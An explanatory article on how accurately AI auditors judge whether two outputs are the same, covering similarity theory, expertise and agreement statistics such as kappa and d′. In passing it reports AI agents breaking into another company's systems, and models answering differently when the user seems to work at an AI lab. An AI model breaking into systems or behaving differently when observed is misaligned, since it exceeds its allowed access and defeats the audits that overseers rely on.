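# How reliably experts judge whether two AI outputs are basically the same

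## What the judgement is and where audits rely on it

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, to find out whether the system behaves as its makers claim or as some rule requires. Companies can audit themselves, but the word usually implies an outside auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most capable ("frontier") systems as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. California's legal definition is narrower. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires for an AI system.

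Much of an audit consists of interviews, documents and tests. In some of the tests, an expert compares two outputs from an AI system and decides whether they are basically the same. The expert may take a few seconds and have no written definition of "the same". An audit's findings can depend on these decisions, so it matters how often experts get them right.

An output is whatever the system produces in reply to one input, such as an answer, a piece of code or an image. A behaviour is a pattern across many outputs or actions, such as a habit of refusing medical questions. A pair is two outputs, or two sets of outputs, that an auditor compares, though in some audit tasks one or both halves are something else, such as a published paper or an incident report. The same-or-different verdict is the auditor's decision on whether the two halves of a pair are basically the same for the purpose of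 the audit.

### An example: three answers about returns

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot, and an auditor asks it how to return a purchase. Answer A reads: "Return it within 30 days with a receipt." Answer B gives the same instructions in more words: "Good question, and no need to rush! You've got 30 days to return it, so take your time deciding whether it's really for you. The one thing we'd ask is that you hang on to your receipt, because you'll need it for the return." Answer C is the same as A except for the number of days: "Return it within 14 days with a receipt."

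C's wording looks far closer to A's than B's does, with seven of its eight words identical. But a customer on day 20 would get a refund under either A or B, and not under C.

An auditor makes an unstructured judgement when they read two of these answers and write "same" because the answers seem to match overall, without using written criteria or required steps. Criteria state which differences make a pair different and how large those differences must be. For the shop, two answers might count as different if their deadlines differ by a day or more, or if they disagree on whether a receipt is needed, while differences in length and tone would be ignored. The auditor would still have to decide some cases, such as whether "about a month" is the same as 30 days, but the criteria specify which differences to judge.

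Whether two answers count as the same depends on the purpose of the audit. If the auditor wants to know whether the chatbot talks down to customers who mention their age, A and B are different because their tone differs. If the auditor only wants to know whether the chatbot leaks other people's personal data, even A and C are the same, since neither answer contains any.

When an audit has the simplest purpose, checking what customers learn about their rights, an auditor who judges A and C to be the same has made a false "same", because the two differ in a way that matters to the audit. Judging A and B to be different would be a false "different", because they don't differ in any way that matters to the audit.

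### Audit tasks that need the verdict

Bias audits often use counterfactual pairs, which are answers to two questions that differ in one detail. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, for example, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) varied the patient's race in medical questions they put to a model. If the answers differ where the detail should make no difference, the auditor has a sign of bias. Auditors can also vary details about the user. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported an experiment in which it varied the identity of the user presented to frontier models and kept the tasks the same. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical.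 An auditor comparing one such pair has to decide whether an extra note of caution makes a different answer or the same answer with a caveat. A small average effect may not show in any single pair, which is one reason auditors also compare whole models by repeated sampling.

A new model version raises a similar problem, because someone who examined last month's model has to find out whether this month's still behaves the same way. AI systems change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Pfohl and colleagues made this kind of comparison with two Google medical models that are now old, Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor, Med-PaLM. Their raters compared the two models' answers to the same questions and judged whether one contained more bias than the other. On a set of ordinary health questions, physicians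 favoured the newer model's answer 2.9% of the time and the older model's 1.1% of the time. Health equity experts favoured the newer one 19.3% of the time and the older one 2.0%. By subtraction, the physicians found no difference more often, in about 96% of pairs compared with about 79% for the equity experts. Both groups used a written rubric that asked only about bias, so finding no difference doesn't mean they judged the answers "basically the same" in general. The percentages also don't show which group was right.

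In a third kind of audit task, the auditor compares an output with a source it may have copied. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to look for copying in 50 research documents written by language models. The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the proposed method matched an existing one point for point, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it came from two or three earlier works without credit. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the suspected sources' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies. Twelve of the 50 documents kept a 4 or 5 with the source authors' agreement. Another six had a score that high but no reply to confirm it.

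Both kinds of error appear in this study. One of the proposals came from an earlier project, whose expert reviewers had not noticed that it followed a published paper step by step under new names (a "resonance graph" in place of a "weighted adjacency matrix"), a technical version of answers A and B. Gupta and Pruthi attribute the miss to the reviewers' task, which was to rate novelty and feasibility, not to search for sources. Their own experts, who were told to presume plagiarism, caught it. Gupta and Pruthi concede that this instruction may also have biased the experts toward finding plagiarism, and in four cases the source authors cut an expert's score by two points or more. Based on the table of verified scores, source authors appear to have responded regarding 18 documents and lowered the scores of six to a 3 or a 2. If so, a third of the accusations that could be checked did not fully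 hold up.

Auditors who count problems must decide when two findings, or two incidents, are really one. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the conduct of its AI agents, which had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Any such total depends on a rule for what counts as one incident. If an agent probes the same website by the same route on Monday and again on Tuesday, a plaintiff has reason to count two incidents and a developer has reason to count one. An auditor without written criteria has little basis for disputing either count.

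Auditors also have to judge sameness when they reword test questions. It remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and rewording can introduce errors. An auditor who suspects that a model saw a published question and its answer in training can reword the question and check whether the model still gets it right. The result is informative only if the new wording asks the same thing. In a hypothetical case, an auditor changes "How many days does a customer have to return a kettle?" to "How many days does a customer have to get her money back on a kettle?" Most people would accept the change, but the two questions have different correct answers if the shop gives refunds for 14 days and exchanges for 30.

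### Which error costs more

The price of a mistake varies from task to task.

| Audit task | A false "same" | A false "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pair in a bias audit | Unequal treatment goes unreported | A charge of bias rests on mere phrasing |
| New version against old | A harmful change reaches users | Staff investigate a harmless rewording |
| Output against suspected source | Honest work faces a charge of copying | A copy passes as original |
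| Two findings or incidents | A separate fault goes unrepaired, and the count is too low | Staff chase one fault twice, and the count is too high |
| Two wordings of a test question | A harder question passes for evidence of memorisation | The auditor discards a usable question |

In a bias audit, a verdict of "different" suggests a problem, while in a plagiarism check "same" does. An auditor who is reluctant to raise alarms will therefore tend to make false "same" judgements in bias audits and false "different" judgements in plagiarism checks. A single figure for that auditor's leniency would not show that the direction of the error changes with the type of audit.

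Which mistake is worse can vary even within one task. Suppose the shop updates its chatbot and an auditor compares 5,000 old answers with 5,000 new ones, nearly all of them harmless rewordings. If the auditor wrongly marks 2% of the harmless pairs as different, about 100 pairs need a second reading, and after a few weeks the second reader may stop looking carefully. For a shop, that could be worse than missing one mistake about receipts. If the chatbot gives out medicine doses, 100 unnecessary readings are a small burden compared with missing a wrong dose.

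### The demand for outside audits

These verdicts matter more now because outside audits of frontier developers are moving from proposals to voluntary commitments and, in some places, legal requirements. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. Illinois law, by contrast, will require developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit from 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest.

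The person who judges must be expert and independent, but how they should reach a judgement is much less settled. Krywko writes that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. OpenAI, which brought in four outside assessors in November, said in a statement that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, which outsiders carry out from inside a company (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

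Auditors are also short of time. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that the volume of material made them delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. The policy analyst Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects competition to increase the time pressure, because auditors who sell their services to developers will compete on speed and cost. He bases this forecast on how credit rating agencies behaved before 2008, not on evidence about AI auditors. If he is right, hurried auditors would be tempted to drop steps such as written criteria and second opinions.

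### How much direct evidence exists

There is very little direct evidence on how accurately experts make this judgement when they work quickly and without written criteria. In a direct test, working auditors would judge pairs of AI outputs under those conditions, and researchers would compare their verdicts with correct answers fixed in advance. The researchers would count both how often auditors called different outputs the same and how often they called equivalent outputs different. If anyone has run such a test, it is not well known.

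Gupta and Pruthi come fairly close to testing the quick verdict, with real experts, real AI outputs and an outside check. But their experts had a rubric, knew what they were looking for and worked slowly and carefully. The outside check also covered only the documents that scored 4 or 5, so nobody knows how many copies the experts missed. The raters in the Med-PaLM comparison had a rubric too, and there was no answer key. Most evidence about the quick verdict is therefore indirect. It comes from research on how people perceive similarity, and from trades such as fingerprint examination, where researchers have tested experts' same-or-different calls on pairs with known answers.

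## How a quick verdict of "basically the same" is formed

An auditor who reads two answers and writes "same" a few seconds later has compared some of their features and ignored others, probably without noticing the choice. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such choices since at least the 1970s, mostly with drawings, countries and physics problems rather than AI outputs.

### Similar in what respect?

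The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (first published in 1970) that calling two things similar means very little without saying in what respect. One can list as many shared properties, or as many differences, as one likes for any two things. For example, the shop's answers A and C are both in English, both mention a receipt and both write the number of days in digits. Counting properties therefore can't show whether two things are similar unless something first limits which ones are relevant. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, quote Goodman's conclusion that "is similar to" "functions as little more than a blank to be filled".

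Goodman's example was luggage at an airport. A spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about who owns them and where they are going. The three could group the same suitcases differently without any of them making a mistake.

The purpose of an audit partly determines which differences between outputs matter. An auditor looking for condescension toward older customers knows to compare tone and ignore deadlines. But the purpose doesn't settle whether one extra "take your time" is condescending, so without written criteria the auditor has to decide that on the spot.

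Medin and colleagues take Goodman's argument seriously, but they think comparing two things narrows, in regular ways, the respects in which people judge them similar. In one experiment they showed 24 students pairs of drawings and asked them to list what each pair shared and how it differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One, for instance, could be seen as having three prongs or four, and students saw it beside an object that clearly had three or one that clearly had four. For the average ambiguous drawing, the students' lists contained 15.75 descriptions that fitted the drawing beside it and 4.86 that fitted the alternative they hadn't seen. With unambiguous drawings the pattern reversed, and students mostly mentioned the features on which the two differed.

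If a chatbot tells customers they have "about a month" to return a purchase, its answer is ambiguous. An auditor may read it as 30 days when comparing it with an answer that says 30 days, and as 28 days when comparing it with one that says four weeks, and so judge both pairs to be the same.

Omissions may be even easier to miss. In *Splitting the Differences*, Markman and Gentner (1993) distinguish differences that line up, such as 30 days against 14, from differences unrelated to what the two things have in common. A receipt rule that appears in only one answer arguably belongs to the second group. Medin and colleagues suggest that people carry details over from one item to the other. For example, someone comparing the United States with England may think of American basketball and assume that the English play it too. If auditors do this, they could judge an answer that never mentions the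 receipt equivalent to one that does.

### Tversky's contrast model

The psychologist Amos Tversky turned the weighing of features into a formula. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats each thing as a set of features and scores how similar a is to b:

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

A and B are the feature sets of a and b. A∩B contains the features that both have, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. In the simplest version, f adds up the weights of the features in a set, and more prominent features weigh more. The non-negative number θ sets how much shared features raise the score, while α and β, also non-negative, set how much the features unique to a and to b lower it.

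Even unweighted counts of features partly predict how similar people judge two things to be. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, and 40 others list each vehicle's features. The number of shared features correlated with rated similarity at 0.68, and the number of unshared features at −0.36.

The shop's three answers show what the weights do. Describe each answer by topic, receipt, deadline, tone and length. A and B share the first three and differ in tone and length, while A and C share everything except the deadline. A difference counts once on each side, since A has "30 days", which C lacks, and C has "14 days", which A lacks. With θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5, the scores are:

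| Weights | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature weighs 1 | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3 |
| Deadline weighs 5, the rest 1 | 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 | 4 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −1 |

An expert who weights everything equally finds A closer to C, and one who gives the deadline five times the weight finds A closer to B. If both call a pair the same when it scores above 2, they disagree about both pairs, although both read carefully and accurately. Because neither has stated any weights, they may not discover that the weights are what they disagree about. Written criteria are one way to set the weights beforehand.

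Experts can also disagree about the cut-off, because Tversky's formula gives a degree of similarity but not the score at which two outputs count as basically the same. Two experts who both weight everything equally would give A and B a score of 1, but they would reach different verdicts if one set the cut-off at 0 and the other at 2.

The weight one person gives to each feature can also change. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Tversky's explanation is that people give more weight to features that divide the options into groups. Poland and Hungary, both communist at the time, drew attention to politics, whereas Norway and Sweden drew attention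 to geography. If the same happens in audits, a verdict on one pair could depend on which other pairs the auditor saw recently.

*On the similarity of features* disputes the model's starting point, arguing that people identify features by judging similarity, so no list of features comes before the judgement. In the shop example, to list "receipt" as something A and B share, one must already have decided that "with a receipt" and "hang on to your receipt" amount to the same instruction. Tversky partly concedes the point, since he treats the feature list as the product of an earlier step that his formula doesn't describe. Two auditors could therefore diverge before they weigh anything, just by dividing the answers into different features.

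### Whether the order of comparison matters

Tversky's model also predicts that swapping the two items can change the score when the question has a direction. "How similar is the new answer to the old one?" puts the focus on the new answer, so features that only the new answer has should count for more than features that only the old one has (α larger than β).

Suppose answer D repeats A and adds "No returns on sale items". If we ignore the small change in length, D shares all five of A's features. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of A to D is 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, because A has nothing that D lacks. The similarity of D to A is 5 − 0.8 = 4.2. An auditor with a cut-off at 4.5 would therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on the order in which the question named the two answers. Order makes no difference for A and B, or for A and C, because the unshared features of each answer in the pair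 have the same total weight.

Tversky's most relevant evidence comes from same-or-different verdicts on letters. He and Yoav Cohen flashed two block letters at 32 people, each for about a millisecond, and asked whether the two were identical. One letter of each pair was a standard that people knew in advance. When one letter contained all the lines of the other, as E contains F, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time if the fuller letter was the standard and 12.4% if the sparser one was. An older experiment on Morse code signals gives weaker support for the same pattern. People said "same" 3.3 percentage points more often, on average, when the shorter signal came first, but the design didn't fix which signal they would treat as the standard, so Tversky had to infer that from the result.

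The evidence is mixed on whether order affects considered ratings. Tversky gave two groups of 77 students the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and they rated North Korea as more like China than China was like North Korea. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to reproduce this with 84 students, some of the same countries and a nine-point scale. The average rating for pairs of animals was 4.88 in both orders, and for countries it was 5.48 and 5.39. They had only about 21 students per condition, but there was little sign of an effect in the averages. An order effect appeared in ratings only when the same person judged both orders. Auditors who take a few seconds fall somewhere between snap judgments and considered ratings, and any order effect on their verdicts is probably a few percentage points.

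### What expertise changes

Experts in a field tend to compare different features from novices. In the best-known demonstration, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), novices sorted physics problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by the principle behind the solution. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, gives "incline" and "pendulum" as typical novice categories and "energy conservation" as a typical expert one. How alike two problems look is not a reliable guide to whether they need the same principle.

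In Tversky's terms, people who learn physics give less weight to the ramp and more to the principle. Something similar probably happens with the shop's answers. A newcomer would group A with C because the wording matches, while someone who knows consumer rights would group A with B.

Surface features still influence experts, however. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people to decide whether two mechanics problems had similar solutions, a task close to giving a same-or-different verdict. The experts relied mainly on the underlying principle, but they still did clearly worse when surface features matched. Even an auditor who knows what to look for therefore risks misjudging a pair like A and C, which are nearly identical in wording but differ in the one detail that matters.

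Physicists also have an advantage over auditors because they agree on what the principles are. In the Med-PaLM comparison, physicians found no difference in bias more often than health equity experts did. Plausibly, the two groups' professions had taught them to weight different things, but the results can't confirm this.

### When a quick impression deserves trust

Some experts can judge both quickly and well. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when they can. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. For instance, nurses in neonatal intensive care could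 spot dangerous infections in babies before blood tests turned positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

Such skill develops only where some features reliably go with one outcome or another, and where people can learn these cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Fire commanders work under both conditions. People who predict the prices of individual shares lack reliable cues, and no amount of practice makes up for that. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

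An AI auditor's work partly meets the requirement of regular cues. An auditor can tell whether two answers give customers the same deadline by comparing the numbers, but no single cue settles whether a more cautious tone amounts to unequal treatment. The systems also change, so a phrase that signals a real difference in one model's answers may be routine wording in the next model's.

Auditors can easily get enough practice, since they can read thousands of pairs in a few weeks, but feedback looks like their weakest point. When an auditor marks a pair as the same, usually nobody looks at it again, so the auditor may learn of a mistake months later or never. When auditors compare a new version with an old one, a verdict of "different" is more likely to get a second reading. The auditor then hears about false "different" verdicts but not about false "same" ones, and learns to call more pairs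 the same. The plagiarism study by Gupta and Pruthi had a similar gap in the other direction, since only documents that scored high for copying went to the source authors.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his hunches come true. Similarly, if a second reader sees the first auditor's verdict and goes along with it, the first auditor may take the agreement as proof of being right.

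Skill at one task doesn't necessarily extend to similar tasks. Kahneman and Klein give the example of financial auditors, who may be expert with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Someone auditing AI outputs may likewise be reliable at catching a changed medicine dose but poor at noticing condescension. Feeling certain is also a bad guide to accuracy, because confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is rather than how good it is.

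### Recognising AI text is a different skill

Some people are remarkably good at telling AI writing from human writing, which might suggest that people can already judge AI outputs quickly and accurately. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave readers 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications, and language models wrote the other half to the same titles and similar lengths. Readers saw the articles in random order, labelled each one as human or AI, gave a confidence score and explained their choice in writing. They received no feedback on which answers were wrong.

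Five experts, who often used language models for writing tasks, caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Four readers who rarely used such models, or never used them for writing, caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, which is close to guessing. Yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.39. Across all 300 articles, the experts' majority vote was wrong once.

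Their skill fits Kahneman and Klein's account, because someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day knows the text is AI-written and so gets thousands of correctly labelled examples without any formal training. The study also shows that a new model can mislead an experienced reader. One of the five experts caught 86.7% of the AI articles in the first batch, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 16.7% of those from its o1-Pro, and none after the researchers instructed o1-Pro to sound human. Russell and colleagues attribute this to o1-Pro's frequent contractions and colloquialisms, which the expert took as signs of a human author. Both models date from 2024 and have long since had successors, so the figures are little evidence of how well anyone recognises AI text today.

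Russell and colleagues' readers judged whether a human or a machine had written a single article, which is a different task from judging whether two outputs are basically the same. Each article had a human or machine author whatever the reader's purpose, but no such fact settles whether an extra note of caution makes an answer different. The readers also weren't especially quick, since pay of $2 an article and roughly $15 to $30 an hour works out to about four to eight minutes on each.

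The biggest difference is in the cues. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%, but rarely mentioned factual accuracy. An auditor often needs to ignore vocabulary and sentence structure. A reader with this skill could probably tell that a chatbot wrote A, B and C, and might immediately notice that B is much chattier but miss that C gives customers 16 fewer days.

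## How to measure whether the verdicts are reliable

An expert's verdicts can be consistent without being correct, so a test of reliability has to measure both. Agreement is how often different experts give the same verdict on the same pair, and repeatability is how often one expert gives the same verdict when shown the same pair again. Accuracy is how often verdicts match an answer that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions.

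### Why experts can agree and all be wrong

Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in Hindustan Times, gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. Suppose five auditors compare that answer with an older one that included the deadline. All five check only the eligibility rules, see that they match and write "same". Their agreement is 100%, and so is their repeatability if they repeat that check next week. But a citizen who relies on the newer answer could miss the deadline. If the audit is about whether people can act on the advice, all five "same" verdicts are wrong, and the auditors' accuracy on this pair is zero.

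A single judge can also give the same verdict every time and be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an automatic grader that marks an answer about the capital of France as correct whenever it contains the word "Paris". The grader would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

If a pair has a correct verdict, disagreement proves that at least one expert is wrong about it. When two experts disagree on 20 of 100 such pairs, at least 20 of their 200 verdicts are wrong, so their average accuracy can't be above 90%. It could be far lower, since they may both be wrong on some of the other 80 pairs.

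Low repeatability limits accuracy in the same way. Guggenmoos-Holzmann describes a clinician who interpreted the same 100 ultrasound scans twice and reached the same result on 88 of them. One of the two readings must be wrong for each of the other 12 scans, so at least 12 of the 200 readings were wrong. The clinician called 25 scans positive at least once, but only 13 of them both times. An auditor with the same record would seem consistent overall but would often change their verdict on the few pairs that lead to a finding.

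### Correcting agreement for chance

Two experts will agree on some pairs even if they guess. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two experts, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of pairs on which the experts agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own proportions of "same" and "different". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

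Here are two imaginary audits of 100 pairs. The experts agree on 80 pairs in both.

| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "same" | 45 | 78 |
| Both say "different" | 35 | 2 |
| Only expert 1 says "different" | 10 | 10 |
| Only expert 2 says "different" | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) | 50.5% | 78.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |

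In the first audit, each expert says "same" 55 times and "different" 45 times. By chance, they would both say "same" on 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of pairs and both say "different" on 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, for a total chance agreement of 50.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60. In the second audit, each expert says "same" 88 times, so they would agree by chance on 78.9% of pairs, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05.

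When one verdict is much more common than the other, kappa can be close to zero even though raw agreement is high. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. Recent AI research contains extreme cases. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of AI models for geographic data, raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but kappa was 0.00. Kappa also fell to 0.000 in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media comments, where one annotator had chosen the more common label every time. Kappa must be zero in that situation because agreement is no higher than chance. If one expert calls all 100 pairs "the same" and the other calls 95 "the same", they agree on 95%, which is also the agreement expected by chance.

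Free-marginal kappa, which Justus Randolph proposed, avoids the problem by assuming that a guesser would choose each verdict equally often. With two possible verdicts, Pₑ is always 0.5, so both audits score (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. Bennett's S, an older measure, is the same for two raters. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) considers S of limited use because it ignores imbalance between the categories. For example, an auditor who has read hundreds of harmless rewordings probably wouldn't guess "different" half the time.

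Researchers still disagree about which chance term is right. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term treats every verdict as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the items are very similar.

Their reply seems to fit the second audit. Each expert flagged 12 pairs as different, but they both flagged only two of the same pairs, when chance alone would give 1.4. So the low kappa reflects a real lack of overlap between the experts' flags. In the first audit, by contrast, the second expert flagged 35 of the 45 pairs that the first expert had flagged. But the low kappa in the second audit doesn't show that the experts are poor judges, because that batch may have contained very few differences.

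Gwet's own measure, AC1, calculates chance agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, the chance term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of all verdicts that are "same". AC1 is 0.60 in the first audit and 0.75 in the second, so by this measure the second pair of experts did better. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, but it also reports Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 can't simply be substituted for kappa. An auditor who switches to AC1 after seeing a low kappa is measuring something different.

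Publishing the four counts in the table is safer, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them. James also recommends confidence intervals, which matter a lot here. By the usual large-sample formula, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.44 to 0.75 in the first audit and from about −0.17 to 0.27 in the second. With a hundred pairs and few flags, the second audit has too little data to determine whether its experts agree modestly or not at all.

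### Larger panels and graded scores

Cohen's kappa requires the same two experts to judge every pair. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more experts, as long as every pair gets the same number of verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha copes with missing verdicts as well, and with graded scores:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the experts' verdicts were pooled and reassigned at random. With a plain same-or-different verdict, each mismatch counts as 1. With a scale from 1 to 5, mismatches can be weighted by distance, so that 1 against 5 counts for more than 4 against 5. Alpha is about 0.60 in the first imaginary audit and 0.06 in the second, almost the same as Cohen's kappa, and it is just as sensitive to a lopsided batch. This sensitivity is how free-marginal kappa and alpha could diverge in the health equity study by Pfohl and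 colleagues.

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, suits numerical scores, such as a rating of how different two answers are. It gives the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the pairs themselves and not from the experts or from random error. It has several forms, and choosing the wrong one can hide a serious disagreement. Say one expert rates five pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for difference, and another rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They rank the pairs identically, so the "consistency" form of the ICC is a perfect 1. The "absolute agreement" form also counts the two-point gap between the experts. The variance between pairs is 2.5 and the variance between experts is 2, which makes the ICC 2.5 / 4.5, or about 0.56. If a score of 4 or more means "different", the first expert flags two pairs and the second flags four. An audit that ends in a same-or-different verdict therefore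 needs the absolute form. (There are further forms for the average of several experts' scores, which is usually more reliable than one expert's.)

Putting together the advice from James and Caban gives a short guide:

| What the experts do | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The same two experts give a same-or-different verdict on every pair | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more experts judge, with equal numbers of verdicts per pair | Fleiss' kappa or alpha |
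| Some verdicts are missing, or experts use a short ranked scale | Alpha |
| Experts give numerical scores | ICC |

### Separating skill from willingness to say "different"

None of these measures uses the correct answers. With known-answer pairs, whose correct verdicts researchers fixed in advance, they can calculate how often an expert flags pairs as different when they truly differ (the hit rate, H) and when they are equivalent (the false-alarm rate, F).

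The two rates have to be considered together, because an expert could catch every difference by calling every pair different. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart from the willingness to say "different". It applies to any area of psychology in which people must discriminate between two types of stimuli, according to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). In the theory's standard form, each pair gives the expert an impression of difference, and the strength of that impression follows a bell curve for each kind of pair. Truly different pairs give stronger impressions on average, but the two curves overlap. The expert says "different" whenever the impression passes a cut-off.

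Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 20% becomes −0.84. An expert who flags 90% of truly different pairs and 20% of equivalent ones has a d′ of 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.1. Someone who can't tell different pairs from equivalent ones has a d′ of 0, however many pairs they flag.

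A separate statistic, c, measures the cut-off. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* gives c as half the sum of z(H) and z(F), which is 0.22 here. The positive value means that this expert leans slightly toward "different" (many textbooks reverse the sign). A more reluctant expert who flags 70% of the different pairs and 5.5% of the equivalent ones also has a d′ of about 2.1. This second expert is about as good at seeing differences, and might match the first if told to flag more pairs.

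This calculation treats the verdict as a yes-or-no detection, but same-or-different tasks have their own decision models because people can reach the verdict in more than one way. People using the independence rule classify each item separately and then check whether the classes match. An auditor would do this by noting "30 days" for one answer and "14 days" for the other. People using the differencing rule sense how far apart the two items are and say "different" if the gap is large enough, which sounds more like an unstructured judgement.

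Two researchers could report very different values of d′ from the same verdicts if they used different rules. For the expert with rates of 90% and 20%, the independence rule gives about 2.8 and the differencing rule about 3.6. The R function described in R Documentation's *d' for Same-different Paradigm* offers both rules and uses differencing by default.

*Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) tested which rule people use. In the experiment, 54 students saw two clouds of moving dots, each for half a second, and rated whether the dots had moved in the same direction, on a six-point scale from "surely same" to "surely different". Their answers ruled out the independence rule and best fitted a differencing rule with two cut-offs, one for each direction of change, although even that rule left large errors. This is weak evidence about auditors,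 because chatbot answers differ along many dimensions and moving dots along only one. For audits, the hit rate and false-alarm rate are the essential figures to report, and d′ is mainly useful for comparing experts on the same task under the same rule.

### How rare differences affect a flag

The expert with rates of 90% and 20% sounds fairly good. But how much one of that expert's flags is worth also depends on the base rate, the share of pairs in the audit that truly differ. If 50 of 1,000 pairs truly differ, the verdicts come out like this:

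| | Truly different | Equivalent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says "different" | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Expert says "same" | 5 | 760 | 765 |

Only 45 of the 235 flags, or 19%, are right. The expert wrongly flagged just a fifth of the equivalent pairs, but there were 950 such pairs, so this produced 190 false alarms. A verdict of "same" is right more than 99% of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when differences are rare. Here it is 80.5%, while someone who wrote "same" on every pair without reading any would get 95%.

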